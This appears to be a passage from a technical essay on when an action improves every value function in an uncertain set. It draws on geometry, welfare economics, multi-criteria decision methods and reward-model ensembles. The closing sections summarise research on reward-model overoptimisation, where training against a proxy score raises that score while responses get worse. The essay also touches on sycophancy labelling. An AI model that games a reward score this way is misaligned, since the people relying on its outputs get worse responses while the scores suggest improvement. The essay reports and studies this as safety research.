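Symmetry is a strong assumption because it makes a candidate that values wildlife exactly as likely as one that values its destruction, and few people would draw up an admissible set like that. The assumption of general position matters much less. *On the Probability that Convex Hull of Random Points Contains the Origin* (Tikhomirov, 2023) shows that Wendel's formula remains almost exact for many discrete distributions, such as gradients whose entries are each randomly $+1$ or $-1$, with an error that shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

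Without symmetry, the formula still gives a lower bound in many cases. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) describes a result that Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001. If the gradients are independent draws from any one continuous distribution, the chance of a common improving direction is at least Wendel's value. It equals that value only if every direction is as likely to raise a randomly drawn candidate's value as to lower it, so a shared tendency to favor some directions can only increase the chance. But the bound doesn't cover a list that somebody has assembled to include opposing views, such as two candidates with exactly opposite gradients.

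Hayakawa and colleagues also prove a bound for independent draws from any distribution at all. For each direction, take the probability that a randomly drawn candidate gains nothing from it. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest such probability, which is the level of opposition to the least controversial direction. As the list grows, the chance that no common improving direction exists first reaches one half at some number of candidates $N^*$, and

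$$\frac{1}{2\alpha} \;\le\; N^* \;\le\; \frac{3d+1}{\alpha}.$$

If the least controversial direction has 1% opposition and there are ten things to adjust, $N^*$ is somewhere between 50 and 3,100. This range is wide, but the bound shows that even a little opposition eventually produces a stalemate. Hayakawa and colleagues show that with 3,000 candidates in this example, the chance of a common improving direction is less than one in a thousand. The list can grow forever without a stalemate only if some direction has no opposition.

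### Proposals made at random

Suppose the agent picks a direction at random and checks whether it is an improvement under every candidate. If the $N$ gradients are at right angles to one another, which requires at least $N$ dimensions, the chance of success is $2^{-N}$, as Räty and Tomon (2024) note in *Bisection Width, Discrepancy, and Eigenvalues of Hypergraphs*. To see why, choose axes that point along the gradients. A direction is an improvement under a candidate when its coordinate along that candidate's axis is positive, and each coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the signs of the others.

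A search would then need $2^N$ proposals on average, and about three times as many for a 95% chance of at least one success. For 20 candidates, the average is about a million. Yet moving along the average of the gradients would raise every candidate's value at $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of its fastest possible rate. An agent that knows the gradients can find this direction by adding them up.

For Wendel's random candidates, the average share of directions that all $N$ approve is also $2^{-N}$, whatever the number of dimensions, because each candidate is equally likely to approve or disapprove of any given direction. With 20 candidates and ten things to adjust, a common improving direction exists half the time, but when it does, these directions make up on average only 1 in 524,288 of all directions.

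Correlation between candidates helps a great deal. For two gradients at an angle $\beta$, Räty and Tomon give the share of directions that both approve as

$$\frac{180^\circ - \beta}{360^\circ}.$$

The share of directions that improve both values is a quarter when their gradients are at right angles and a third when they are 60 degrees apart. The jobs and wildlife gradients in the marsh are 135 degrees apart, which gives the eighth of all directions found earlier. Räty and Tomon have no simple formula for three or more gradients, but they prove that small positive inner products between the gradients raise the share above $2^{-N}$ for $N$ gradients, by an amount roughly proportional to the sum of those products.

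When every pair of gradients is 60 degrees apart, so that their inner product is one half, the chance that a random direction gives all $N$ candidates a positive gain has a simple formula, $1/(N+1)$. We can pick a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution. The candidates' gains are then jointly normal, with correlations equal to the inner products. Since these are all one half, we can write the gain of candidate $i$ as $(Z_0 + Z_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are independent standard normal variables. Every gain is positive exactly when $-Z_0$ is smaller than all of $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$. Because $-Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are $N+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens with probability $1/(N+1)$.

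| Candidates | Average proposals needed, gradients at 90° | Average proposals needed, gradients at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 21 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 51 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | 101 |

Slepian's inequality implies that raising any of the correlations between normal variables can't lower the probability that they are all positive. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses the inequality for a different problem. For a common correlation $r$ above one half, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) gives a lower bound on this probability that falls roughly as $N^{1-1/r}$. At $r = 0.75$, this rate is one over the cube root of $N$.

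The figures in the table apply to changes proposed at random, but people rarely propose things that way. The trustees would mostly suggest changes they expected their colleagues to like, so more of their proposals should pass.

### A cone of candidates

The agent may know only roughly which way the right gradient points. Suppose the admissible set contains every candidate whose gradient is within an angle $\theta$ of a central gradient, with $\theta$ less than 90 degrees. This set is infinite, but the licensed directions are easy to describe.

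If a direction is at an angle $\varphi$ from the centre of the cone, the candidate gradient furthest from it lies on the opposite edge, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the direction. Every candidate gains if this angle is less than 90 degrees. The common improving directions are therefore those within $90^\circ - \theta$ of the centre.

In three dimensions, the share of directions within an angle $\psi$ of the centre is $(1 - \cos\psi)/2$. When $\theta = 30^\circ$, $\psi = 60^\circ$ and the share is 25%. In any number of dimensions, the share is the probability that a random direction's cosine with the centre exceeds $\cos\psi$. (*Communication over Individual Channels* (2009) uses the same fact for a double cone.) This cosine is usually small in higher dimensions, because the squares of a direction's cosines with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average.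 In a hundred dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about 0.1 in size, while a licensed direction must have one above 0.5 when $\theta = 30^\circ$.

The central direction is within an angle $\theta$ of every candidate's gradient, so in any dimension it raises each candidate's value at no less than $\cos\theta$ times that candidate's fastest possible rate.

| Widest angle $\theta$ | Share of fastest rate, central direction | Licensed share, 3 dimensions | Licensed share, 10 dimensions | Licensed share, 100 dimensions |
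|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | at least 98% | 41% | 30% | 4% |
| 30° | at least 87% | 25% | 6% | 1 in 20 million |
| 60° | at least 50% | 7% | 0.03% | about 1 in $10^{31}$ |

When $\theta$ is 30 degrees, an agent that knows the centre can move along it and lose at most 13% of any candidate's fastest rate, even in a hundred dimensions. An agent that proposes directions at random in that many dimensions would need about twenty million attempts to find one that every candidate endorses.

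Agreement also depends on whether the candidates fill the cone. A hundred gradients that are all 60 degrees apart are each about 45 degrees from their average, and one random direction in 101 is an improvement under all of them. In the same hundred dimensions, if the candidates include every direction within 45 degrees of a centre, only about one random direction in $10^{16}$ is an improvement under all of them. The guaranteed rate along the centre is about 71% in both cases. The full cone contains the worst-case candidate for every direction, while a list of a hundred leaves most of those candidates out. Adding candidates inside the cone therefore barely lowers the guaranteed rate for an agent that takes the central direction, but it can make random search hopeless.

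### Finite menus

Many decisions involve choosing from a fixed menu of options rather than choosing a direction. Suppose the candidates rank the options independently and without ties. A random option then beats the default for all $N$ candidates with probability $2^{-N}$, the same probability that a random direction improves on all of them when their gradients are perpendicular. But the number of undominated options goes up as candidates are added.

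Research on many-objective optimisation has closely studied the effect of adding objectives, which correspond here to candidate value functions. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) start with two random options. With $N$ objectives, each option has a $1/2^N$ chance of dominating the other, so the chance that either does is $1/2^{N-1}$. With 15 candidates, that is one pair in 16,384.

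Jon Bentley and colleagues studied the average number of undominated options in a whole menu in 1978. To calculate it, sort the menu from best to worst according to the last candidate. Only the $k-1$ options above the one in place $k$ can dominate it, and one of them does so if it also ranks higher for all the other candidates. The option in place $k$ is therefore undominated with the same probability as a random option in a menu of $k$ options with one candidate fewer. Writing $A(n,N)$ for the average number of undominated options among $n$, we get

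$$A(n,N) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{A(k,N-1)}{k}, \qquad A(n,1) = 1.$$

For a menu of 100 options, this gives the middle column below. The last column is $100 \times 2^{-N}$.

| Candidates | Undominated options, on average | Options that beat the default for everyone, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 44 | 3 |
| 10 | 94 | 0.1 |
| 20 | almost 100 | 0.0001 |

With two candidates, many options pass the unanimity rule and few are undominated. With ten, nearly everything is undominated and usually nothing passes.

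A longer menu works against this trend. For a fixed number of candidates $N$ and a large menu of $n$ options, *Statistics of Partial Minima* (Ben-Naim, 2007) gives the average number of undominated options as approximately $(\ln n)^{N-1}/(N-1)!$. This number grows more slowly than the menu, so the undominated share eventually falls towards zero. The share tends to one if the menu stays fixed and the number of candidates increases. If both increase, the result depends on which grows faster. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) shows that each option's chance of being undominated can tend to one while the number of dominated options still grows without limit, because the menu is getting so long.

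Allmendinger and colleagues checked the pattern on artificial problems with 1,024 options, each a combination of ten yes-or-no choices. Every objective gave each choice a random score and averaged the ten scores. Under 5% of the options were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99% with twenty. Similar combinations get similar scores, so the options were not independent and the result doesn't depend on the idealised model above. Dominance is more common if the objectives are positively correlated and less common if they conflict.

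Evolutionary algorithms often improve a population of designs by preferring those that no other design dominates. In *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, Corne and Knowles (2009) explain that with five or more objectives, most of the population is likely to be undominated, so dominance no longer identifies which designs to build on. They compared several ways to rank undominated designs on problems with 5 to 20 objectives, and simple variants of "average ranking" usually did best. But averaging ranks lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on another, so it can favour options that the unanimity rule forbids.

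### More things to adjust

Adding dimensions makes a shared improving direction more likely to exist but harder to find by chance. With 40 of Wendel's random candidates, the chance that one exists is 0.05% in ten dimensions, 50% in 20, 99.95% in 30, and 100% in 40 or more. If every gradient direction is equally likely, the gradients also approach right angles to each other as the number of dimensions grows, and the best rate of improvement guaranteed under all 40 candidates approaches $1/\sqrt{40}$, or about 16%, of the fastest possible rise.

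The chance that a random proposal succeeds stays at $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. For a full cone of candidates, adding dimensions makes random proposals even less likely to succeed, but the central direction remains as good as before.

The agent needs information about the gradients. With 400 things to adjust, it could change each one slightly in turn and record how much every candidate's value changes. If the measurements are accurate, these 400 tests would give it a good estimate of all 40 gradients, and it could then calculate a direction that improves every candidate's value.

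## How much agreement real value sets leave

Researchers have counted how often real sets of value functions agree, for options ranging from countries to chatbot responses. They usually report the share of option pairs in which one option dominates the other. The baseline is $1/2^{N-1}$, the share for $N$ unrelated criteria from the last section.

### Countries under every weighting

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index (HDI) scores each country on health, education and income and averages the three scores. The weights are equal, mainly because there is no accepted reason to prefer others. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, examined which comparisons between countries hold under any weights. The 177 countries in the 2004 data form 15,576 pairs, and in 10,875 of them (69.8%) no choice of weights reverses the order.

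This admissible set is infinite, but only the extreme weightings, which put all the weight on one score, need to be checked. A country is therefore ahead of another under every weighting if it is ahead overall and no lower on any score. Australia leads Sweden by 0.006 on the index and is higher on all three scores, so it leads under every weighting. Ireland leads Canada by the same margin, but Canada has the higher health score, and moving 5 percentage points of weight to health from each of the other two scores puts Canada ahead.

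The result also doesn't depend on how the index scales each score. For example, replacing income with its logarithm doesn't change how countries rank on income.

Each decided pair has one winner, so if the default were a country picked at random, on average about 35% of the others would beat it under every weighting.

The share is so high because healthy countries also tend to be educated and rich. Foster and colleagues measure this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two criteria put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. From their figures, health and education agree on about 77.5% of pairs, health and income on 83%, and income and education on 79%. These three rates determine how often all three criteria agree. Leaving ties aside, for any pair of countries either all three criteria agree on the order or exactly two of them do, so

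$$\text{share with full agreement} = \frac{a_{12} + a_{13} + a_{23} - 1}{2},$$

where each $a$ is the agreement rate of two criteria. This gives about 70% for the HDI.

Foster and colleagues also tested the Environmental Performance Index, for 149 countries, and the Index of Economic Freedom, for 157.

| Index | Criteria | Pairs decided under all weights | Unrelated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human development, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% | 25% |
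| Human development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental performance | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental performance | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental performance | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Economic freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The three environmental rows use the same underlying data, combined into two, six or ten scores. Agreement falls as the number of scores rises, but only because the separate scores conflict in ways that the combined ones hide. Adding criteria does not by itself reduce agreement, since Foster and colleagues prove that copying a criterion and splitting its weight between the copies changes nothing.

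With ten criteria, even substantial correlation leaves most pairs undecided. The criteria in the economic freedom index all agree on only one pair in fifteen, though that is more than 30 times as many as unrelated criteria would agree on. The worst conflict between two criteria, measured by the lowest tau, doesn't reliably predict how many pairs are decided. The lowest tau is −0.34 in the economic freedom index and −0.24 in the ten-score environmental index, yet the economic freedom index has four times as many decided pairs. The lowest tau does set an upper limit on the share of pairs decided, because all the criteria can't agree more often than any two of them do.

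*Composite Indices*, a later article by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, also examines redundancy among components. If the components always agreed, every comparison would be safe, but the components would be redundant, because any one of them would give the same ranking as all of them together.

Excluding extreme weightings by requiring each HDI score to get at least a quarter of the weight raises the share of decided pairs from 69.8% to 91.8%. But a restricted set doesn't guarantee a high share. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) found that more than two-thirds of countries' HDI improvements between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to their alternative weights. The journal version (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) assumes that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component.

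### Income distributions

Economists who compare income distributions often use a much larger admissible set. Each candidate is a sum over everybody's income, $\sum_i u(x_i)$, where $u$ is increasing and concave. More income is then always better, and an extra pound is worth at least as much to a poorer person as to a richer one. The candidates can differ in how much more it is worth.

The Lorenz curve shows what share of all income goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20%, and so on. In 1970, Anthony Atkinson showed that if two distributions have the same average income, one is at least as good according to every such candidate exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere lower than the other's. This relation is called Lorenz dominance. In 1983, Anthony Shorrocks extended the result to distributions with different averages by multiplying each curve by its distribution's average income, which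 gives the generalised Lorenz curve. For two societies of the same size, one dominates the other if, for every $k$, its $k$ poorest people together have at least as much income as the other's $k$ poorest, and for some $k$ they have more.

Again, the extreme candidates explain why such a simple test is enough. On any finite list of incomes, an increasing concave function is a positive mixture of functions that count income only up to some cap $z$, plus a constant. Let $S_k$ be the total income of the $k$ poorest of $n$ people. The value of the distribution under a capped function is

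$$\sum_i \min(x_i, z) = \min_k \left[ S_k + (n-k)\,z \right],$$

because the lowest total comes from counting the poorest people's incomes in full and $z$ for everyone else. If no $S_k$ is lower in one society than in the other, then no capped total is lower, and neither is any mixture of them. The converse holds too, since setting the cap at the income of the $k$-th poorest person recovers $S_k$.

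| Distribution | Incomes | Poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| B | 1, 5, 9 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| C | 1, 7, 12 | 1 | 8 | 20 |

A and C both dominate B, but neither dominates the other. C has a third more income than A, yet a candidate value function that counts income only up to 2 gives A a total of 6 and C only 5.

Moore's *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* reports that Bishop, Formby and Thistle applied generalised Lorenz dominance to two international datasets and could rank about 82–84% of the pairs of income distributions. They also tried rank dominance, which compares the poorest person in one distribution with the poorest in the other, the second poorest with the second poorest, and so on. This test admits every increasing $u$, including functions that favour giving to the rich,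 but it still ranked 75–78% of the pairs.

This is probably because average incomes differ so much between countries. If people at every rank are richer in one country than in another, the richer country ranks higher however much weight a candidate value function gives to the poor. Countries with similar averages are harder to rank because their generalised Lorenz curves can cross more easily. *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, by Magdalou and Moyes, describes generalised Lorenz dominance as a widely accepted first step that ranks distributions only partially.

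### What a person's choices settle

In the cases so far, the admissible set came from general principles. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, build it from a few choices that a person has made. They admit every value function that reproduces those choices and adds up a separate score for each criterion. Doing better on a criterion never lowers its score. One option is necessarily preferred to another if every admissible function ranks it at least as high. To check this, a linear program subtracts the second option's value from the first's and finds the smallest difference that any admissible function gives. The preference is necessary if that difference isn't negative.

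With no stated choices, the only necessary preferences are those that follow from dominance on the criteria. Each new choice removes candidate value functions, so the number of necessary preferences never falls, and it rises if dominance hadn't already settled the choice.

Greco and colleagues give the example of a chief executive hiring a sales manager. Their table scores 15 applicants, who form 105 pairs, on sales experience, international experience and human qualities. Dominance decides 23 of the pairs, or 22%, slightly below the 25% expected if the criteria were unrelated. When the executive ranks four applicants he has met, two of them equally, the number of decided pairs rises to 34. It reaches 38 when he places a fifth applicant, Martin, below the two favourites and above the other two.

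Three of those last four pairs come from chaining the executive's preferences together. The fourth, Petron over Psorgos, requires assuming that scores are added together. The executive ranks Martin, who has no sales experience, above Fourny, who has some, so Martin's large lead in human qualities must outweigh the deficit in sales experience. Petron has an even larger lead over Psorgos in human qualities and a smaller deficit in sales experience, so Petron must rank above Psorgos.

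A simple model shows how quickly choices can settle the rest. Suppose there are two criteria and the only unknown is the weight on the first. For any pair of options that involves a trade-off, some threshold weight makes the two equally good, and a person's choice between them reveals which side of the threshold their weight is on. Let the thresholds and the true weight be independent draws from the same continuous distribution. After $k$ choices, a new pair is undecided only if no earlier threshold lies between its own threshold and the true weight. Those two must be neighbours among the $k+2$ draws, which has probability $2/(k+2)$.

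| Choices stated | Trade-offs undecided, random questions | Trade-offs undecided, halving questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 10% | 0.0004% |

The last column assumes that the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and that each question halves the remaining range. As in the search for improving directions, choosing questions well matters far more than asking many of them. Good questions are harder to find when there are many criteria. Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017) use rules of thumb to pick them, because there are too many possible sequences of questions to check.

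Stronger assumptions can also decide more pairs. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) keeps only the simplest models that fit the choices, so its results also depend on simple models being right. If the choices contradict each other, no candidate remains to rank any action above the default, so the unanimity rule approves no action.

The method also extends to groups. The strictest version in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) requires agreement among all the value functions compatible with any member's choices.

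### Judgements of AI responses

Developers of language models often ask several people to judge the same responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the three authors labelled 299 responses for sycophancy, meaning that the model agreed with the user inappropriately. Pairs of authors agreed on 91%, 93% and 97% of the responses. By the same arithmetic as for the HDI, all three agreed on 269 (91%) of the 297 responses they all labelled.

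However, the three authors were answering the same factual question, and preferences usually vary more. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts. Agreement was close to 80% among people and above 90% among language models acting as annotators. If each pair among three people agrees on 80% of choices between two responses, all three agree on 70%, about as often as the three HDI scores do. The models' higher agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because models with similar training may share blind spots.

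Some of the disagreement comes from people answering inconsistently rather than from differences in values. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a fixed preference but reports the wrong one with some constant probability, that repeat rate implies an error rate of 20%. Ten people with identical preferences would then all give the same answer only about 11% of the time. An agent that treated every raw answer as reflecting an admissible value function would find almost no improvements it could act on, even though everyone had the same preferences.

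Measured agreement also depends on which responses people see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in, for example, whether they preferred religious or secular answers. The responses of 21 language models varied much less. When a model produced four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. People can't reveal a disagreement about religion if every response they see is secular, so high agreement on such a dataset may not hold when the options are more varied.

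A long list of similar reward functions would also give a false impression of consensus. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares reward formulas that each pick a best and a worst text from eight. Two formulas that combine the same components in slightly different proportions picked the same two texts for 97.8% of the inputs on which both made a choice. When the components changed, agreement fell to 60.2% in one comparison and 14.2% in another.

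In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They prove that a small set can come close on average, but a unanimity rule is sensitive to minorities that an average can miss. With ten equally weighted functions, an objection shared by 2% of people must either count as at least 10% or be left out, and leaving it out gives a squared error of only 0.0004. They also show that removing outlying functions does little harm to the overall match, but one of those functions might have been the only one to block an action under the unanimity rule.

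### Options selected for a high score

Among the ten countries with the highest HDI in 2004, only 4 of the 45 pairs (9%) keep the same order under all weights, compared with 70% for all countries and 25% for unrelated criteria. Foster and colleagues point to the narrow differences in HDI among these countries. If two countries have the same average, neither can dominate the other, because a lead on one score must be offset by a deficit on another. Selecting options for a high average leaves many that are close in total and differ mainly in their trade-offs. Even when each score must get at least a quarter of the weight, fewer than half of the pairs keep the same order.

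This selection was mild, since it only picked from countries that already existed. None of the countries, income distributions or job applicants in these studies came from a search for the highest value of one function, and the language models' responses were mostly ordinary samples. Health, education and income rise together across countries because of how countries have developed. An optimiser that pursued income alone could reach combinations that no country has shown, and the three scores might not agree there, despite the 70% figure.

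## Why candidates that fit the same data part in new situations

An agent that searches for improvements will often propose something unlike anything in the data from which it learned its candidate value functions. Candidates that were indistinguishable on that data can then rank the proposal in opposite ways.

### Many models with the same fit

Very different models often predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, and many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best. Breiman's three example equations have no variable in common. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, from different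 random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

The Rashomon set contains all the models that fit the available data about equally well, usually with an error within a small margin of the lowest. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that someone with only the data can't tell which of these models generated it. So if an agent learns values from data, every value function in the Rashomon set is a candidate unless something other than the data rules it out.

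In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when people use models outside their training conditions. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. This is a problem when the models behave differently elsewhere, as they often do, because their scores on held-out data don't show the difference.

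### What the data leave free

One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a simulated epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $b$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $b - 1/D$, so the early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. But the first pair of values implies that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%. In the simulation, the fitted pair depended on the initial value of $D$ given to the fitting procedure.

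Learned values can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a reward model, which scores responses, adds $w_1$ times a response's accuracy to $w_2$ times its length. In the training data, accuracy and length happen to rise and fall by equal amounts, so the data fix only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, say at 2.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its feature. Here the two features are always equal, so every update changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (2, −2) ends at (3, −1). Both models give the same score to each response in the training data and to each test response from the same source. But if an agent proposes to make a response longer without making it more accurate, the first model adds 1 to the score for each unit of extra length,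 while the second subtracts 1.

With real data, the features would sometimes differ, but perhaps only slightly. If their difference varies a tenth as much as their common movement, gradient descent corrects errors in the weight on the difference a hundred times more slowly than errors in the weight on the common movement. The result then depends on when training stops as well as on the initial weights.

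D'Amour and colleagues found an example of this in genetics. Many genetic variants fall into clusters that are almost perfectly correlated, so a researcher can predict a trait from any one variant in a cluster. They used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. All did about equally well on British test data. In a non-British population their accuracy varied far more, and a model's score there was only weakly correlated with its British score (a rank correlation of 0.135).

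The effect also appears in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 25% of ordinary images from a selection of classes, but on 51% of images that showed the same classes in unusual settings. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because average accuracy on the unusual images was only 26%, and two classifiers that are both wrong can give different answers.

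### An ellipsoid of candidates

For linear value functions, we can calculate exactly how much the unanimity rule permits. Suppose that a change $v$ in the features alters a candidate's value by $w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the candidate's list of weights. The data give a best estimate $\hat w$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how uncertain the weights are and how their errors go together. The admissible set contains every $w$ within $\beta$ standard deviations of the estimate, measured in all directions at once:

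$$(w - \hat w)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (w - \hat w) \le \beta^2.$$

These candidates fill an ellipsoid around $\hat w$, which is long in the directions that the data constrain poorly. To find the candidate that likes $v$ least, write $w = \hat w + \beta\, \Sigma^{1/2} u$, where $u$ is any arrow of length at most 1. Then $w \cdot v$ equals $\hat w \cdot v$ plus $\beta$ times the inner product of $u$ and $\Sigma^{1/2} v$. This is smallest when $u$ points directly away from $\Sigma^{1/2} v$, so every candidate gains from $v$ exactly when

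$$\hat w \cdot v > \beta \sqrt{v^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, v}.$$

The left side is the estimated gain, and the right side is a penalty for relying on uncertain weights. (If they are equal, the least favourable candidate is indifferent, and the unanimity rule still permits the change.)

Suppose there are two features, one familiar and one novel, with $\hat w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 2$. The weights' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar feature and 1 for the novel one. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have an estimated gain of 1, but (1, 0) passes because its penalty is 0.2, while (0, 1) fails because its penalty is 2.

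A change may also combine the features. For $(1, t)$, the condition is

$$1 + t > 2\sqrt{0.01 + t^2}.$$

Squaring both sides and solving $3t^2 - 2t - 0.96 = 0$ gives limits of about −0.32 and 0.99.

| Change | Estimated gain | Gain under the least favourable candidate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.52 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0.06) | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.01 |
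| (1, 2) | 3 | −1.00 |

An agent that trusted the estimate would add as much of the novel feature as it could. The guaranteed gain, however, peaks when $t$ is about 0.06 and then falls. On a diagram with equal units, the licensed directions fill a wedge of about 63 degrees, or 17% of all directions. If the agent knew the novel weight as precisely as the familiar one, they would fill 45%. (Whether further data would narrow the ellipsoid in the direction that matters is a separate question.)

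The penalty depends on what an action changes, not on the situation as a whole. If the default already contains a lot of the novel feature, an action that doesn't change that amount incurs no penalty for it, because each candidate assigns it the same value before and after.

An agent with a neural network can't list every candidate that fits its data, so researchers train a few and treat them as a sample. A small sample can easily miss the least favourable candidate. If the novel weight has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, each sampled candidate has an 84% chance of approving (0, 1). Five independent samples would all approve it 42% of the time, even though at least one candidate in the ellipsoid does not. With 20 samples, this falls to 3%.

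### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Reward models for chatbots are usually language models trained further on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers can use a reward model's scores to choose among responses or to train the chatbot. Pushing either method far enough may raise the scores while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. In 2023, two groups tested whether using several reward models together, known as an ensemble, would prevent it.

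Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, sometimes after flipping 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for later training (fine-tuning). The seed determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the part that outputs the score.

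They compared the average of the five scores with two cautious alternatives: the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In the simpler test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and the ensemble picked one. Neither cautious method showed any overoptimisation, though the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). When they instead used the scores to train the language model, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with a small added penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times larger, and performance suffered.

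Using the lowest score is close to the unanimity rule, but it can allow changes that unanimity forbids. Suppose two candidates score the default at 0 and 3 and an alternative at 1 and 2. The lowest score rises from 0 to 1, but the second candidate ranks the alternative below the default, so the unanimity rule forbids it. Apart from ties, the two rules agree if each score is measured as a gain over the default. Measuring gains also removes an ambiguity in preference data. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show whether all of a model's scores for that prompt are shifted by a constant, but the constant cancels out of any comparison with the default. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had to correct for this ambiguity in *Helping or Herding?* before they could combine scores.

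Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, using different seeds, and fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For example, the largest ones, with 3 billion parameters, judged pairs of summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

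They disagreed much more about which summary was best, especially if they came from different pretraining runs:

| Summaries to choose from | Same top choice, shared pretraining | Same top choice, different pretraining | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The scores are more informative than agreement on the top choice, which would fall anyway as the list grows because there are more close competitors. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat a random summary by 2.21 points on its own scale. The average gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. So the other models still scored the choice as an improvement on average, but a smaller one, and models with the same pretraining shared part of the error.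 When Eisenstein and colleagues used a reward model to train the language model, the reward models' rankings of its responses differed more as training went on.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also gave the best results. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a single model's pick beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging across five pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' mistakes. A separate language model not trained on this data found more overoptimisation in the trained chatbots.

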